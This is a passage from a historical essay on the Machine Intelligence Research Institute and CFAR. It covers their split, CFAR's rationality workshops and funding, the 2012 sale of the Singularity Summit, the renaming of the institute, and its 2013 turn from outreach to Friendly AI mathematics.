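They also shared an interest in gifted students. In spring 2012, several of the institute's staff and Paul Christiano, then one of its research associates, were designing SPARC, a summer camp for high school students with exceptional mathematical ability. The April progress report linked the camp to both the new organization and the search for "elite young math talent" that might be useful in the institute's own research. The camp met at the University of California, Berkeley, from 6 to 13 August 2012, and CFAR continued to help run it every summer.

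### The minicamps of 2012

Salamon's team tested its lessons on small groups every week and revised them after each test. One early lesson dealt with sunk costs, which are money or effort that a person cannot get back and that should therefore not affect the next decision. The team wrote a presentation and exercise booklets for it. In March the organizers offered a prize to Less Wrong members who suggested good exercises.

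CFAR then held two three-day camps, on 11–13 May and 22–24 June, and an eight-day camp on 21–28 July, each for about two dozen people. The short camps cost $650 and the long one $1,500, including meals and a shared room. The advertised teachers were CFAR's four founders, along with the institute's director, Muehlhauser, and its best-known researcher, Yudkowsky.

Salamon planned five hours of classes a day, mostly exercises, with shared meals and outings between them. Students would practice Fermi calculations, which are rough estimates of a quantity based on a few guesses about its parts. They would also apply Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to ordinary life. The organizers singled out one exercise from the year before, on the value of information. A person choosing between two jobs, for example, could estimate how likely a week's trial was to change the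 choice, how much better the new choice would be, and how long the benefit would last. The trial would be worth doing if the expected benefit exceeded its cost. Students also had classes on body language, dress and social courage, and could book individual meetings about their careers.

The fees did not cover the costs. The organizers put lodging and meals at about $115 per person a night, and a three-day camp took four nights. That left $190 from each fee, or less than $5,000 from a class. Salamon estimated that preparing each camp took about five people more than a month of full-time work, most of them on $3,000 a month, so pay alone came to about $15,000. She acknowledged that the price was too low to sustain the camps and expected it to rise. It did, and the usual price up to 2020 was $3,900.

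*Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, May 2012* (MIRI, 2012) reported that the first camp had surpassed the staff's expectations, but gave no figures. The July newsletter promised that CFAR would go beyond exit surveys and use randomized controlled trials to study how rationality training affects people's lives over the long term. In such a trial, researchers randomly choose who attends and later compare them with the people who did not. The 2011 camp had five times as many applicants as places, so a camp like it could supply both groups.

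CFAR later published a longitudinal study of workshops between February 2014 and April 2015. Such a study follows the same people over time, but it cannot show how much of any change came from the workshop unless it also follows similar people who did not attend.

### How separate the two became

For the first two years, the institute and CFAR appeared to divide the work in practice. CFAR ran seven main workshops in 2013 and nine in 2014, and held its first European workshops that November. The institute had stopped offering general training, and in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), its representatives listed rationality training among the jobs it used to do and now left to groups like CFAR.

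Rationality training returned to the institute in July 2015, when CFAR ran a three-week MIRI Summer Fellows Program for possible researchers. That same month the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with existential risk, recommended $111,757 for a CFAR workshop for 45 promising AI students. Rice and Naik could not establish whether the workshop and the fellows program were the same event.

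In July 2016, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of GiveWell Labs, granted CFAR $1,035,000 over two years, partly because it understood that the Summer Fellows Program had been fairly successful at recruiting staff for MIRI. In explaining the grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that CFAR's management fell below the foundation's usual standard and had improved little in two years, with the Summer Fellows Program as a possible exception. CFAR's most recent winter fundraising appeal had gone badly and left it with very small reserves.

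The foundation decided to fund CFAR anyway, mainly because CFAR had already drawn able people into work on AI risk and other causes that effective altruists favored. It also believed that the workshops had played a significant part in the founding of the Future of Life Institute. Most of the money was for raising salaries, hiring staff to run the office and making other organizational improvements, and $120,000 went to a European version of SPARC. The foundation worried that CFAR might mainly attract people with no background in AI. After deciding on the grant, it finished an evaluation of MIRI and came to think that finding researchers for the institute was worth substantially less than it had assumed, though it remained quite unsure.

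Open Philanthropy's grant, CFAR's largest up to then, was thus meant to bring in recruits. This motive was almost the opposite of what had been hoped for in 2011, which was that the training could find its own supporters who cared about good reasoning and had no view on AI.

CFAR made the connection official in December 2016, when Salamon announced on Less Wrong that it would focus on AI safety. Her second post on the subject discussed what people had valued in CFAR's "cause neutrality", its earlier practice of not favoring one cause over others. Galef stepped down as president at the end of the year and Salamon took her place. Galef's new project, which began within CFAR, was to help people who disagreed, in technology companies and universities for example, find the point their disagreement depended on. Salamon assured readers that the project would "not have opinions on AI". CFAR was thus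 separating some of its rationality work from AI, as the institute had done on a larger scale four years earlier.

CFAR and MIRI later worked together more closely. CFAR held a workshop for MIRI's researchers in November 2017. In February 2018 the two began a joint workshop series called AI Risk for Computer Scientists, which combined CFAR-style material with discussion of AI risk. They held eight workshops that year and many more in 2019. CFAR's *Official Records* page lists MIRI among its recent grantors, for programs aimed at AI safety researchers.

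In *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025), Salamon wrote that a large majority of CFAR's donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI, who gave because it recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help in some other way. She added that effective altruists paid a significant share of the workshop fees. By her account, CFAR mostly did not find the separate donors that the split was supposed to allow, and only partly found a separate audience.

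She also criticized what this did to the teaching. She wrote that she had been frightened about AI all the time and came to workshops partly to make progress on it. The guests who seemed most worth inviting back were those who might do good work on AI safety, donate, or organize the community. Many guests came hoping the workshops would change them, and some of the staff wanted this too. A skeptic in 2012 might have feared something like this, but it developed gradually, and the many former students who made friends or changed careers did not necessarily regret it.

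### Since 2020

Open Philanthropy made a final grant of $375,000 in February 2020, enough for about a year, and CFAR stopped its workshops when the pandemic began. By then about 1,900 people had attended a CFAR program lasting four days or more. Its main workshops did not resume for about five years. Kingsley (2025) writes in *June 2025 Experimental Mini-Workshop* that the return began when he offered to teach a few classes at a summer camp and other instructors joined in.

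In autumn 2025 CFAR announced two pilot workshops, one in California in November and one near Austin, Texas, in January 2026. Each would take about 25 people for four and a half days and cost $2,000 to $5,000, depending on income. CFAR also asked people to call it "A Center for Applied Rationality", because it no longer wanted to seem like the only place for such work. The instructors now all work part-time, partly because full-time teaching had been hard on them and partly because people who don't depend on CFAR for their living find it easier to ask whether it should close. Salamon reported that the atmosphere in November was much more relaxed and that the staff enjoyed their guests.

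Duncan Sabien, who had worked at CFAR for three years, commented under the announcement, *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, that he would strongly discourage friends and family from attending the workshops. He wrote that some staff had not reliably put participants' interests first and had sometimes pursued aims they did not disclose, though he thought this had not been a problem for at least 95 percent of participants. He declined to give details, and another commenter objected that nobody could answer or resolve a charge of that kind. Salamon's own account of the old workshops partly supports Sabien's charge.

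CFAR's finances remain insecure. In 2025 it received $150,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival, and $166,000 from a private donor. Salamon admitted that she did not yet have a proven plan for covering its costs, and CFAR later told donors that its winter appeal had fallen short. It still went ahead with the January workshop. In June 2026, *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* (Kingsley and pregreene, 2026) invited applications for another, from 30 September to 4 October in the San Francisco Bay Area.

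The workshops are again mostly about reasoning, but AI remains part of the charity's stated mission. Charity Navigator's *Center for Applied Rationality* lists that mission as research into the thinking of individuals, groups and machines, including looking for ways to align machine intelligence and improve human reasoning, and testing whether ideas from one field work in the other.

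## The sale of the Singularity Summit and the change of name

The rationality camps had never covered their costs, so handing them to CFAR saved the institute money. The Singularity Summit had begun to make a profit, and in August 2011 the institute meant to keep it. Its strategic plan, adopted that month, called for corporate sponsors and for Summits outside the United States, perhaps in Australia, if they could cover their costs. A few months later, Singularity University offered to buy the conference.

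According to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), the offer to buy the Singularity Summit came in late 2011 and the sale closed in December 2012. In between, the institute held one more Summit, in San Francisco. The buyer also acquired the name "Singularity Institute", so the institute became MIRI.

### What Singularity University bought

Kurzweil, who had helped start the Summit, had also co-founded Singularity University in 2008 and was its Chancellor. The university taught students and business leaders about fast-moving technologies at a campus in NASA's research park at Moffett Field, California. Its corporate partners included Google, Cisco and Genentech.

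On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it had acquired the Summit. Under the agreement it would also acquire "the Singularity Institute brand", including the web address singularity.org. The institute would continue under a new name, which it had not yet chosen, and would help to produce the Summit "in some succeeding years".

One report, *Singularity University Keeps On Acquiring* (2012) on the technology blog 33rd Square, described the purchase as including the rights to the name "Singularity Institute". The blog copied most of its text from the announcement, so the phrase is probably a paraphrase of "brand" and not evidence of another term of the sale.

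The institute described the deal to its supporters a little differently than the buyer did. In December it wrote that it would change its name "to reduce brand confusion", and in January it wrote that it had agreed to do so. It did not mention either time that it had sold the old name. The two descriptions are compatible, but only the buyer's makes clear that the institute could not have gone back to its old name later.

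Supporters complained that journalists and acquaintances who heard of the Singularity Institute immediately thought of Kurzweil or assumed that it was part of Singularity University. The university had bought Singularity Hub, a popular technology website, only days before it bought the Summit, and 33rd Square described both purchases as an effort to merge the various Singularity brands.

Rob Nail, the university's chief executive, said the Summit would enrich its teaching and expand its global network. He planned a bigger conference on the subjects the university already taught, including AI, robotics, energy, medicine, entrepreneurship and design. He also praised the institute's research on the implications of AI.

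Muehlhauser said in the announcement that the payment would help the institute expand its technical research, and that it was looking to hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists. He was also willing to give up the old name, because the meaning of "singularity" had broadened since 2000. In the January newsletter he gave Vassar much of the credit for making the Summit worth buying, and called the sale "the non-profit equivalent of a successful exit". An exit is the sale of a start-up company by its founders.

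### The money

Neither side announced a price. The institute told its supporters only that it would receive a "sizable chunk of funding". ProPublica's figures from the institute's tax returns give some indication of the amount, through two kinds of income. One is program-service income, which a charity earns from its own activities, such as ticket sales.

| Year | Program-service income | Sales of assets |
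|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $158,891 | $0 |
| 2011 | $282,134 | $0 |
| 2012 | $295,086 | $332,324 |
| 2013 | $1,203 | $365,806 |

The institute's total assets at the end of 2011 were only $439,304, so it is hard to think of anything other than the Summit that it could have sold for $332,324 in 2012. The 2013 figure is less certain. It may be a second payment for the Summit, or it may include profit from selling investments, since the institute's investment income rose from $481 in 2012 to $22,876 in 2013. If both sums came from Singularity University, the price was about $698,000. If only the first did, it was about $332,000. ProPublica's summary does not identify what the institute sold. The full returns and the accountant's reviews for 2012 and 2013, which MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page links to, may settle the question.

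The institute put most of the money into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team", and told supporters that the fund did not pay for its daily operations. This was partly a message to donors, who might have concluded from the sale that the institute no longer needed gifts. The institute opened its winter appeal on the day of the sale, seeking $115,000, which a group of larger donors would match (MIRI, *2012 winter matching challenge*, 2012). In January Muehlhauser repeated that the fund would not cover daily costs and asked for help with those. By then the institute had raised $93,000 and moved the deadline from 5 to 20 January.

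The fund could start a research team but could not keep one going for long. Even if all $332,324 went into the fund, it would pay four researchers for only about a year at Yudkowsky's salary of about $80,000, before payroll taxes and office costs.

By selling the Summit, however, the institute gave up nearly all its earned income. *SIAI*, the outside review of its tax returns, had found that all its program-service income up to then came from the Summit. The figure for 2012 may also include fees from CFAR's first camps, which took place before the two organizations had fully separated. Program-service income fell to almost nothing in 2013.

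Most of that income was spent on the conference. The Summit was free until 2008, when the institute began to charge for tickets and accept sponsors. Its costs rose every year, and income roughly kept pace until 2010, when the reviewer found the first surplus. The size of later surpluses is unclear. If the Summit kept a third of its income, or about $100,000 a year, the lower estimate of the sale price would equal more than three years' profit, and the higher estimate about seven.

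The sale also saved the institute a good deal of work. The institute's spending fell by about $612,000 between 2012 and 2013. The sale probably accounts for much of this, though CFAR's departure must account for some. Willey, who had run the office and organized the last three Summits, left at the end of 2012. She had married and moved to Michigan, and the institute needed her less without the conference. Anissimov left the following month.

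The sale looks like a good deal on these figures, but they leave out donations. The institute's summary for 2011 included both gifts and ticket sales in the $300,000 that the Summit brought in, and a donor who first met the institute at a conference might keep giving for years.

### The audience

The arguments in *SIAI*, a 2011 review, weigh against the sale. *SIAI* considered the Summit the institute's clearest success and warned that "Losing the Summit would be a blow to ensuring a safe future". It argued that a conference that paid for itself was free publicity that took nothing from the institute's other programs, so the institute gained if the Summit persuaded even a few people to donate or to work on the problem. Recordings of the talks reached hundreds of thousands of people online, and *Popular Science*, *Popular Mechanics*, the *Guardian* and *TIME* had all covered it. *SIAI* also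 argued that repeated exposure made strange ideas about the future less alarming, so experts who were interested but afraid of ridicule might begin to work on them.

MIRI's page on the Summit gives the usual attendance as over 800, with about 25 speakers a year. The institute held nothing on this scale afterwards. MIRI's *2013 in Review* gives audience estimates, made from memory, for six of its general talks that year, with about 40 people at Stanford, 30 at Oxford, 20 at Facebook, 40 and 15 at two smaller technology companies, and 50 at a conference on effective altruism. Together, by these estimates, the six talks drew less than a quarter of the usual Summit attendance. The institute described them as more targeted, which is fair, since people who come to hear one speaker on AI risk are probably more interested in it than people who come for a weekend of talks on many subjects.

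The Summit covered a wide range of subjects. In 2012 the animal scientist Temple Grandin spoke on how different people think, the psychologist Steven Pinker on the history of violence, and the science writer Carl Zimmer on viruses. Of the 17 sessions that MIRI lists for that year, Muehlhauser's was the only one by a member of the institute's staff. A few others dealt with AI and its future, including a talk by Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute on how bad people are at predicting AI.

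Two weeks after the change of name, JoshuaFox (2013) argued in *The Singularity Wars*, a short history for newcomers published on Less Wrong, that the Summit had always been off-topic for the institute and closer to what Singularity University did. He thought its main use was to get famous speakers onto the institute's stage, which suggested that they took the institute seriously even if they did not share its views. Karnofsky had already made much the same point as a criticism.

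A past donor, commenting on JoshuaFox's post as Larks, was delighted that the institute had sold the Summit. Larks found it bizarre that the institute had given stage time to people who did not really agree with it, and expected to donate more now than if the institute had kept the conference. This is only what one person said they would do, but it shows that the Summit could also put donors off.

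The strongest case for the Summit is the people it brought together. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg both spoke in 2010, the year they founded the AI company DeepMind. Chalmers, Tegmark and the psychologist Gary Marcus had also spoken, and in January 2013 Muehlhauser listed all three among the leading academics with whom Vassar had built relationships for the institute. He credited Vassar personally, and Vassar might have met them without the Summit. But a well-known academic is easier to approach with an invitation to speak to 800 people than with a request for help on a problem he has never heard of.

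### Choosing the new name

The institute announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), on 30 January 2013, eight weeks after the sale. It had discussed the choice at length and done some market research, and it used the results to answer an objection it expected from supporters, that the name gave little idea of what the institute did.

The institute considered this an advantage. Researchers had told it that they could feel awkward working for an organization whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and that a name should leave room for an organization to change what it works on. The institute said universities had learned this long ago, choosing names such as the Center for Intelligent Systems at Berkeley, the Stanford AI Laboratory, the Santa Fe Institute, the Institute for Advanced Study, and MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.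 It added that "MIRI" was easy to spell and pronounce, and that the name suited its move towards technical research.

The institute did not reveal how many people it had asked or which other names it had tried, so nobody can judge how good its market research was. Among the examples, the names of the Santa Fe Institute and the Institute for Advanced Study give no subject, while the other three name a field in which the laboratory does many kinds of work. The institute's new name fit neither group, because it named a whole field and the institute worked on only one problem within it.

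JoshuaFox wrote in his history that he liked the new name but thought it perhaps too broad, since any AI research group could use it. The institute wanted to make a good outcome from advanced AI more likely and did not want machine intelligence to arrive as soon as possible, though a stranger might well suppose from the name that it did. But the institute was trying to hire mathematicians in 2013, and they could put the new name on a résumé without having to explain it.

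He also welcomed the loss of two terms he considered taboo, "singularity" and "artificial intelligence". The second had been in bad repute since the "AI winter" of the early 1990s, when inflated hopes for the technology collapsed and funding fell. He had worked for a software company whose founder had a doctorate in computer science, and even there nobody used the term. "Machine intelligence" was rare enough to have none of these associations. His evidence comes from business, though, and the Stanford and MIT laboratories that the institute held up as models had both kept "AI" in their names.

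Most supporters who commented on the announcement approved. A few were sorry to lose the old name, and one found the new one awkward to say aloud. Commenters also noticed that "Miri" is the title of a *Star Trek* episode set on a planet where a disaster has killed all the adults, and a member of the institute assured them this was a coincidence.

### From singinst.org to intelligence.org

The institute had used the address singinst.org since 2000. JoshuaFox found it so hard to remember that for months he kept typing siai.org, which belonged to the Self Insurance Association of Illinois.

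The better address, singularity.org, belonged to someone else until 2011. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* traces its history through archived web pages. The address once hosted an apparently unrelated blog, and by June 2011 it held only a domain registrar's placeholder page. From July to October that year it redirected visitors to a page of frequently asked questions on the institute's site, so the institute evidently controlled it by then.

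JoshuaFox originally wrote that a "domain-squatter", someone who registers a desirable address only to sell it, had abandoned singularity.org. A commenter called matt, who seemed to know about the purchase, objected that the previous owner had published some relevant information there and linked to other organizations, had sold the address rather than abandoned it, and had behaved honestly throughout. Muehlhauser agreed, and JoshuaFox apologized and corrected his post.

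The institute must have moved its main site from singinst.org to singularity.org in 2012, because it wrote in its announcement of 30 January 2013 that it would be operating from singularity.org "for a little while longer". The *Timeline* dates the move to between February and May 2012 but reverses its direction, and explains it as a sign that the institute was turning from public advocacy to research. That explanation is wrong, because the institute was adopting an address that advertised the singularity.

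It kept this address for only about a year before the sale forced it to move again. The institute promised a new site at intelligence.org before 5 March 2013, almost exactly three months after the sale, so the agreement may have set a deadline for handing over singularity.org. The institute would have preferred miri.org but could not get it.

The new site opened in the second half of February. MIRI said the design reflected its shift from movement-building to technical research. The front page prominently featured its research and research advisors, and the site had separate pages for prospective volunteers, interns, visiting fellows and research fellows. The designer, Katie Hartman, had also designed CFAR's site. The institute kept its archive of recordings and transcripts from all seven Summits and moved it to the new address.

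### The mission statement

The institute told supporters in January that its mission "remains the same" and quoted the short version of the mission statement from its 2011 strategic plan. But the wording of the mission in its tax returns changed that year.

Since 2010, the institute's stated purpose had centered on the theory of safe self-improving AI. From 2013, it was to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact". To this end, according to the *Timeline*, the institute would do relevant research, raise awareness of the issue, advise researchers, leaders and laypeople around the world, and "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals".

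The *Timeline* describes the new statement as a sharper focus on AI safety. The institute did drop the general clause about surviving future technologies, which would have allowed it to work on engineered diseases or nuclear weapons. But it also broadened the statement by adding raising awareness and advising leaders, in the same year it decided to do less outreach. Charities tend to write their legal statements of purpose broadly to avoid ruling out something that later proves useful.

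The last clause is the most striking because it restored, in 2013, the institute's original aim of building a Friendly AI itself, which the 2010 statement had left out. The institute would do so only "as necessary", which presumably meant if nobody else seemed likely to do it safely. "Humane, stable goals" is the definition of a Friendly AI, though the clause doesn't use that name.

The wording of the four aims has lasted much longer than the plans of 2013. Civic Intelligence's *Machine Intelligence Research*, a page compiled from tax data, shows the same aims in the institute's 2022 return, with "leaders" mistyped as "leasers".

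### *The Singularity Wars*

JoshuaFox's title was a joke, since there had been no war. He would have expected two organizations in the same part of California, with nearly the same name and quite different aims, to fight over the name, but he had heard only of confusion among outsiders. He was one of the institute's unpaid research associates, and so not a neutral observer, but he had known it since 2005 and had often disagreed with its strategy and administration.

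He traced the trouble to the word "singularity", which has three main meanings. Yudkowsky used it to mean an intelligence explosion. Kurzweil used it to mean accelerating change, the steady speeding-up of technology in general, which he expected to transform human life around the 2040s. The third meaning, a point beyond which nobody can predict the future, comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, another Summit speaker. Yudkowsky had lectured on the three schools at the 2007 Summit, so the institute had long known that its audience might understand its name differently.

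JoshuaFox went further and argued that Singularity University had little to do with the singularity even in Kurzweil's sense. It mostly encouraged people to develop the next generation of technology, which he considered important, and paid little attention to the end of human life as we know it. Its graduates had started saying they had been "at Singularity last week", as someone might mention Harvard, and he took this as a sign that the word was finished.

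Muehlhauser commented that the university would certainly dispute this. In Kurzweil's sense, the singularity is the whole process of acceleration up to the point of transformation, and the university tried to help people contribute to that process or at least "ride the wave". JoshuaFox replied that Kurzweil often talked about a future time when change would be blindingly fast, whereas the university dealt with the current slow stage. He also admitted that people at the institute had influenced his opinion. He saw no point in arguing over words and accepted that the brand could now mean technological change in general.

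Muehlhauser also disputed JoshuaFox's statement, taken from Wikipedia, that Kurzweil, the institute's most famous supporter, had served on its board from 2007 to 2010. He doubted that Kurzweil had served for long or attended more than one meeting. Muehlhauser had not been there himself, but as far as he could tell from the minutes, Kurzweil and Tyler Emerson, the executive director at the time, had misunderstood each other, and for most of his supposed term Kurzweil did not know he was on the board. If Muehlhauser was right, the episode fits his other complaints about the institute's early management.

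He also corrected the claim that Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was already up and running. It had started in mid-2012 and attracted a lot of press, but it had no funding and was waiting for the result of a large joint application with the Future of Humanity Institute. JoshuaFox had counted both as friendly rivals of the institute and had been misled by the publicity.

Their last disagreement was about recruitment. JoshuaFox approved of the split with CFAR because he thought rationality training had distracted the institute from AI, even if it attracted able people. He had come across the institute's website by chance in 2005 and had assumed that others would do the same. Muehlhauser answered that the writings on AI had brought in several useful people, including Helm and the donor Edwin Evans, but too few, which was why Yudkowsky had turned to rationality. JoshuaFox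 conceded that the rationality work had brought in good people much more effectively. Neither of them mentioned the Summit as a source of recruits, though at least one director, Kagan, had come to the institute through it.

JoshuaFox explained the peaceful ending with "Coase rules!" The economist Ronald Coase argued that if two parties can bargain easily, property will end up with whichever of them values it more, no matter who owned it first. The theory fits the sale well, since a general conference on technology and a name that made people think of Kurzweil were worth more to Singularity University than to an institute that wanted to hire mathematicians. But it covers only the two parties who bargain, so it does not show that the sale was good for the people who came to the Summit, or for those who might have first heard of AI risk there.

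### The Summit after 2012

The outcome was probably a loss for those people. MIRI's page on the Summit describes it as an annual conference that the institute produces with Singularity University, but the talks listed there end in 2012. Singularity University later held its own summits on much the same technologies it had named in the announcement. The joint Summits expected under the agreement do not seem to have happened.

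According to the *Timeline*, some commentators worried at the time that Singularity University's broader program would dilute the Summit's concern with the long-term future. It adds that events such as EA Global, the main conference series of the effective altruism movement, eventually took over the Summit's themes, which is only partly right. EA Global has given a good deal of attention to risks from AI, but it is mainly for people who already want to do good as effectively as they can, and somebody interested in robots or regenerative medicine would have little reason to go.

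The institute and the university stayed on good terms. In 2013 Singularity Hub, a website that the university had bought just before the Summit, published Helm's review of *Our Final Invention*, a book for general readers on the dangers of AI. The institute estimated that the review had led to at least 60 sales of the book by the beginning of January 2014.

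## Why the institute chose mathematics over outreach

By the end of 2012 the Singularity Institute had given up its conference and its courses, and most of the money from the Summit was in a fund for a research team. In its December newsletter, the institute announced that it was time to say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". Muehlhauser thought that after twelve years of mostly movement-building, the community had enough qualified people that the institute could hire some if it raised the money.

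He did not name anyone who was ready to join the staff, but he introduced four new research associates. Benja Fallenstein was a mathematics student in Vienna, Bill Hibbard was an emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and Mihály Barasz worked at Google and was also one of the donors matching gifts that winter. Marcello Herreshoff, a Stanford mathematics graduate, had worked with the institute from time to time since 2007, two years before Less Wrong existed. The institute therefore had a small pool of potential recruits, not all of whom had come through Less Wrong.

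Between January and March 2013 the institute spent dozens of hours planning its strategy and consulted more than 20 outsiders. It published the result, *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*, on 13 April (MIRI, 2013). In it, Muehlhauser announced that the institute would put less effort into public outreach and give priority to the mathematics of Friendly AI.

### What counted as research

Muehlhauser sorted the institute's past work into expository, strategic and Friendly AI research. Expository research organizes and explains arguments that only a few specialists know, often from conversations or old mailing lists. His chapter with Salamon on the intelligence explosion is an example. He thought the expository papers had been very useful, though mostly outside academic journals. Thousands of people read them on the institute's website, and the staff sent them to dozens of new contacts every month.

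Strategic research asks how AI may develop and which actions now would reduce the danger. One of Muehlhauser's examples was a 2012 paper by Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, for which the institute's researchers collected 257 predictions about AI made since the 1950s from the literature. Of these, 95 included a timeline for AI's arrival. Many placed it 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of the decade in which they were made, and experts did not seem to predict any better than other people. The institute later added a note to its newsletter that the findings rested on an error in the dataset, which seems to support Muehlhauser's argument that good strategic research is hard to do.

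The institute had long cared about Friendly AI research, which is work on the design of the AI itself. When Karnofsky interviewed its staff in February 2011, they listed theoretical work ahead of publishing for prestige and "evangelism", and one of their main questions was how a system could keep rewriting its own source code while keeping the same goal. In 2013 the institute kept the question but changed how much of its money and time went into it.

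### Philosophy problems and math problems

Muehlhauser divided the open questions about Friendly AI into "philosophy problems" and "math problems". A philosophy problem is a question nobody yet knows how to state clearly. His example was how to extrapolate human values, which roughly means working out what people would want if they knew more and thought more carefully. A math problem is stated clearly enough for a mathematician to start work on it. His example was the Löbian obstacle, a difficulty that self-modifying systems have in trusting their successors. The institute hoped to eventually turn all the philosophy problems into math problems.

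He gave several precedents. People had long talked loosely about information until Claude Shannon gave it a measure in 1948. If the possible messages have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the average information in a message is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits. A fair coin toss carries one bit, and a toss of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten carries about half a bit, because the result is less surprising. Andrey Kolmogorov did something similar for simplicity in 1965 by defining the complexity of a string of symbols as the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. By this measure, a string of a million ones is much simpler than a string of a million random digits.

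Ray Solomonoff used a related idea in 1964 to make sense of induction, the step from past observations to predictions. His method considers every program that could have produced the observations and gives a program of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already given a precise meaning to rational choice. They proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions acts as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function, a numerical score for outcomes.

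The last precedent is closest to the institute's own interests. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. Douglas Hofstadter argued that two "superrational" players would realize that they must reach the same conclusion, and would therefore cooperate. Moshe Tennenholtz made this idea precise by replacing the players with computer programs that can read each other's code. If both players submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different program.

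These are impressive cases, but Muehlhauser chose them because they had succeeded. A fair test would also count the philosophical questions that mathematicians failed to make precise, or made precise in a way that missed the point. Wei Dai, a Less Wrong member known for his own decision theory, raised a related doubt later in 2013. He thought Solomonoff's induction and the standard theory of rational choice had both once looked very good and then turned out to be incomplete or not quite right. He did not see how a Friendly AI team could become confident enough in similar new ideas to build something on them that it had to get right.

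### The case against more outreach

Muehlhauser gave two reasons for doing less outreach. He was not sure that more of it would achieve much, and he thought Oxford and Cambridge could now do it better. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had recently begun to talk more to the public about AI, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was starting to do the same, and both had a prestige that MIRI could not match.

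In November 2012 the technology site CNET reported on the Cambridge centre's plans under a headline about killer robots and "Cambridge brains". But the centre still had no funding in February 2013, so in April Muehlhauser was relying partly on an organization that might not have been able to do the work.

He gave no figures for the value of further outreach, though the institute's supporters had seen some value in it. Tallinn, one of its donors, told Karnofsky in 2011 that the Summit was a useful place to discuss and spread its ideas, according to notes that GiveWell (2011) published. Tallinn also wanted research into ways to make AI development safer, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut an AI down if its behavior strayed from expected norms. Karnofsky objected that nobody could tell whether tools designed so early would be useful, and Tallinn agreed that this was hard to assess.

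The best evidence on outreach came from Muehlhauser's questions to new donors and workshop participants. When he asked how they had found the institute, the most common answer in 2013 was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. He thought Yudkowsky might do more good in some months by writing more of it than by writing about strategy. So outreach was still bringing in useful people, but through a novel, which Oxford and Cambridge were unlikely to write. The decision makes better sense as a judgment about conferences and publicity than about outreach in general. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) describes the institute's return to addressing the public and policymakers a decade later.

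### The case for mathematics over strategy and exposition

Muehlhauser thought the institute could still pay for simple expository papers but doubted they were worth much more effort. Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy were about to publish a survey of proposals for dealing with AI risk, and Bostrom was writing a book on superintelligence that would set out the basic arguments.

Muehlhauser still valued further strategic research if it was good. Shulman would spend nearly all of 2013 on it, and Yudkowsky had spent most of the first three months of the year studying the economics of an intelligence explosion. But Muehlhauser said the institute could not easily buy more, because very few people had both the knowledge and the analytic ability to do it. He said newcomers could not catch up because the experts had never written most of their analysis down clearly.

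This argument is reasonable for new staff but weaker for the people the institute already had. If only a handful of people in the world could do good strategic research, and MIRI employed two of them, it might have had more reason to keep both doing it. Muehlhauser answered that MIRI's comparative advantage was in technical work. The Future of Humanity Institute was also producing strategic research, whereas nobody had done more than Yudkowsky to develop the technical side of Friendly AI, and MIRI had become the place where people met to work on it. This seems right for Yudkowsky in particular.

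Muehlhauser also expected mathematics to gain more attention in universities. Strategic research on AI crosses several disciplines, is speculative, and depends on assumptions that many academics reject, such as the view that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal. A mathematician can enjoy a clearly stated problem without accepting these assumptions. Within hours of the institute posting a draft result, Fields Medal winner Timothy Gowers and several other professional mathematicians had commented on it.

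An early comment from a famous mathematician is good evidence that mathematicians would look at the work, but it does not show that the work would help make AI safe. Muehlhauser preferred math problems to philosophy problems because good philosophy was hard to buy and attracted less interest. Both reasons concern how easily the institute could get work done and noticed, not whether the problems ready for mathematicians were the most important ones.

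### Testing before hiring

In 2012 the institute imagined recruiting a team through a long process that would cost money at every step. As described in the Less Wrong post *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, it would train promising people in AI risk and rationality, concentrate on those who became deeply committed, choose the most altruistic, trustworthy and hard-working of these, and give them three-month trials before picking the best few.

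In 2013 Muehlhauser appealed to "Lean Nonprofit" principles, which adapt the lean startup method to charities. Companies that follow the method test their guesses about what customers want with small, quick experiments before committing to a product. The institute's product was Friendly AI mathematics, and it did not yet know who could produce it or under what conditions. It therefore planned a series of short workshops that varied in size and participants. Each would cost about $5,000, so a single salary like Yudkowsky's would have paid for about sixteen.

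The institute had already tried a workshop in November 2012, mainly to find out how large a team should be and whether the chosen problem was tractable. It saw only a small chance of an important result, but the participants thought they had got one, worth perhaps one to three papers. Muehlhauser planned to hire once he had more evidence of this kind, and in the meantime he invited mathematicians as visiting fellows.

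This was sensible for an organization that had wasted money on its earlier programs. A workshop can show whether people work well together for a week, but it is weaker evidence of whether someone can stay with an unsolved problem for years. Muehlhauser also admitted that the institute was somewhat short of money for new researchers, so it might have had to wait to hire them anyway.

### Whether the institute had to build the AI

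Muehlhauser thought it was reasonable to object that a small charity was unlikely to build a Friendly AI before someone else built a dangerous one. On Less Wrong in 2013 he wrote that he doubted the most likely route to a good outcome involved MIRI building most of a Friendly AI itself, and that his strategy did not depend on it. He argued that humanity would be better off if more safety research existed by the time advanced AI was close, whoever then used it. He still saw some chance that MIRI would have to build the AI, if it came within about 20 years and nobody with more money cared.

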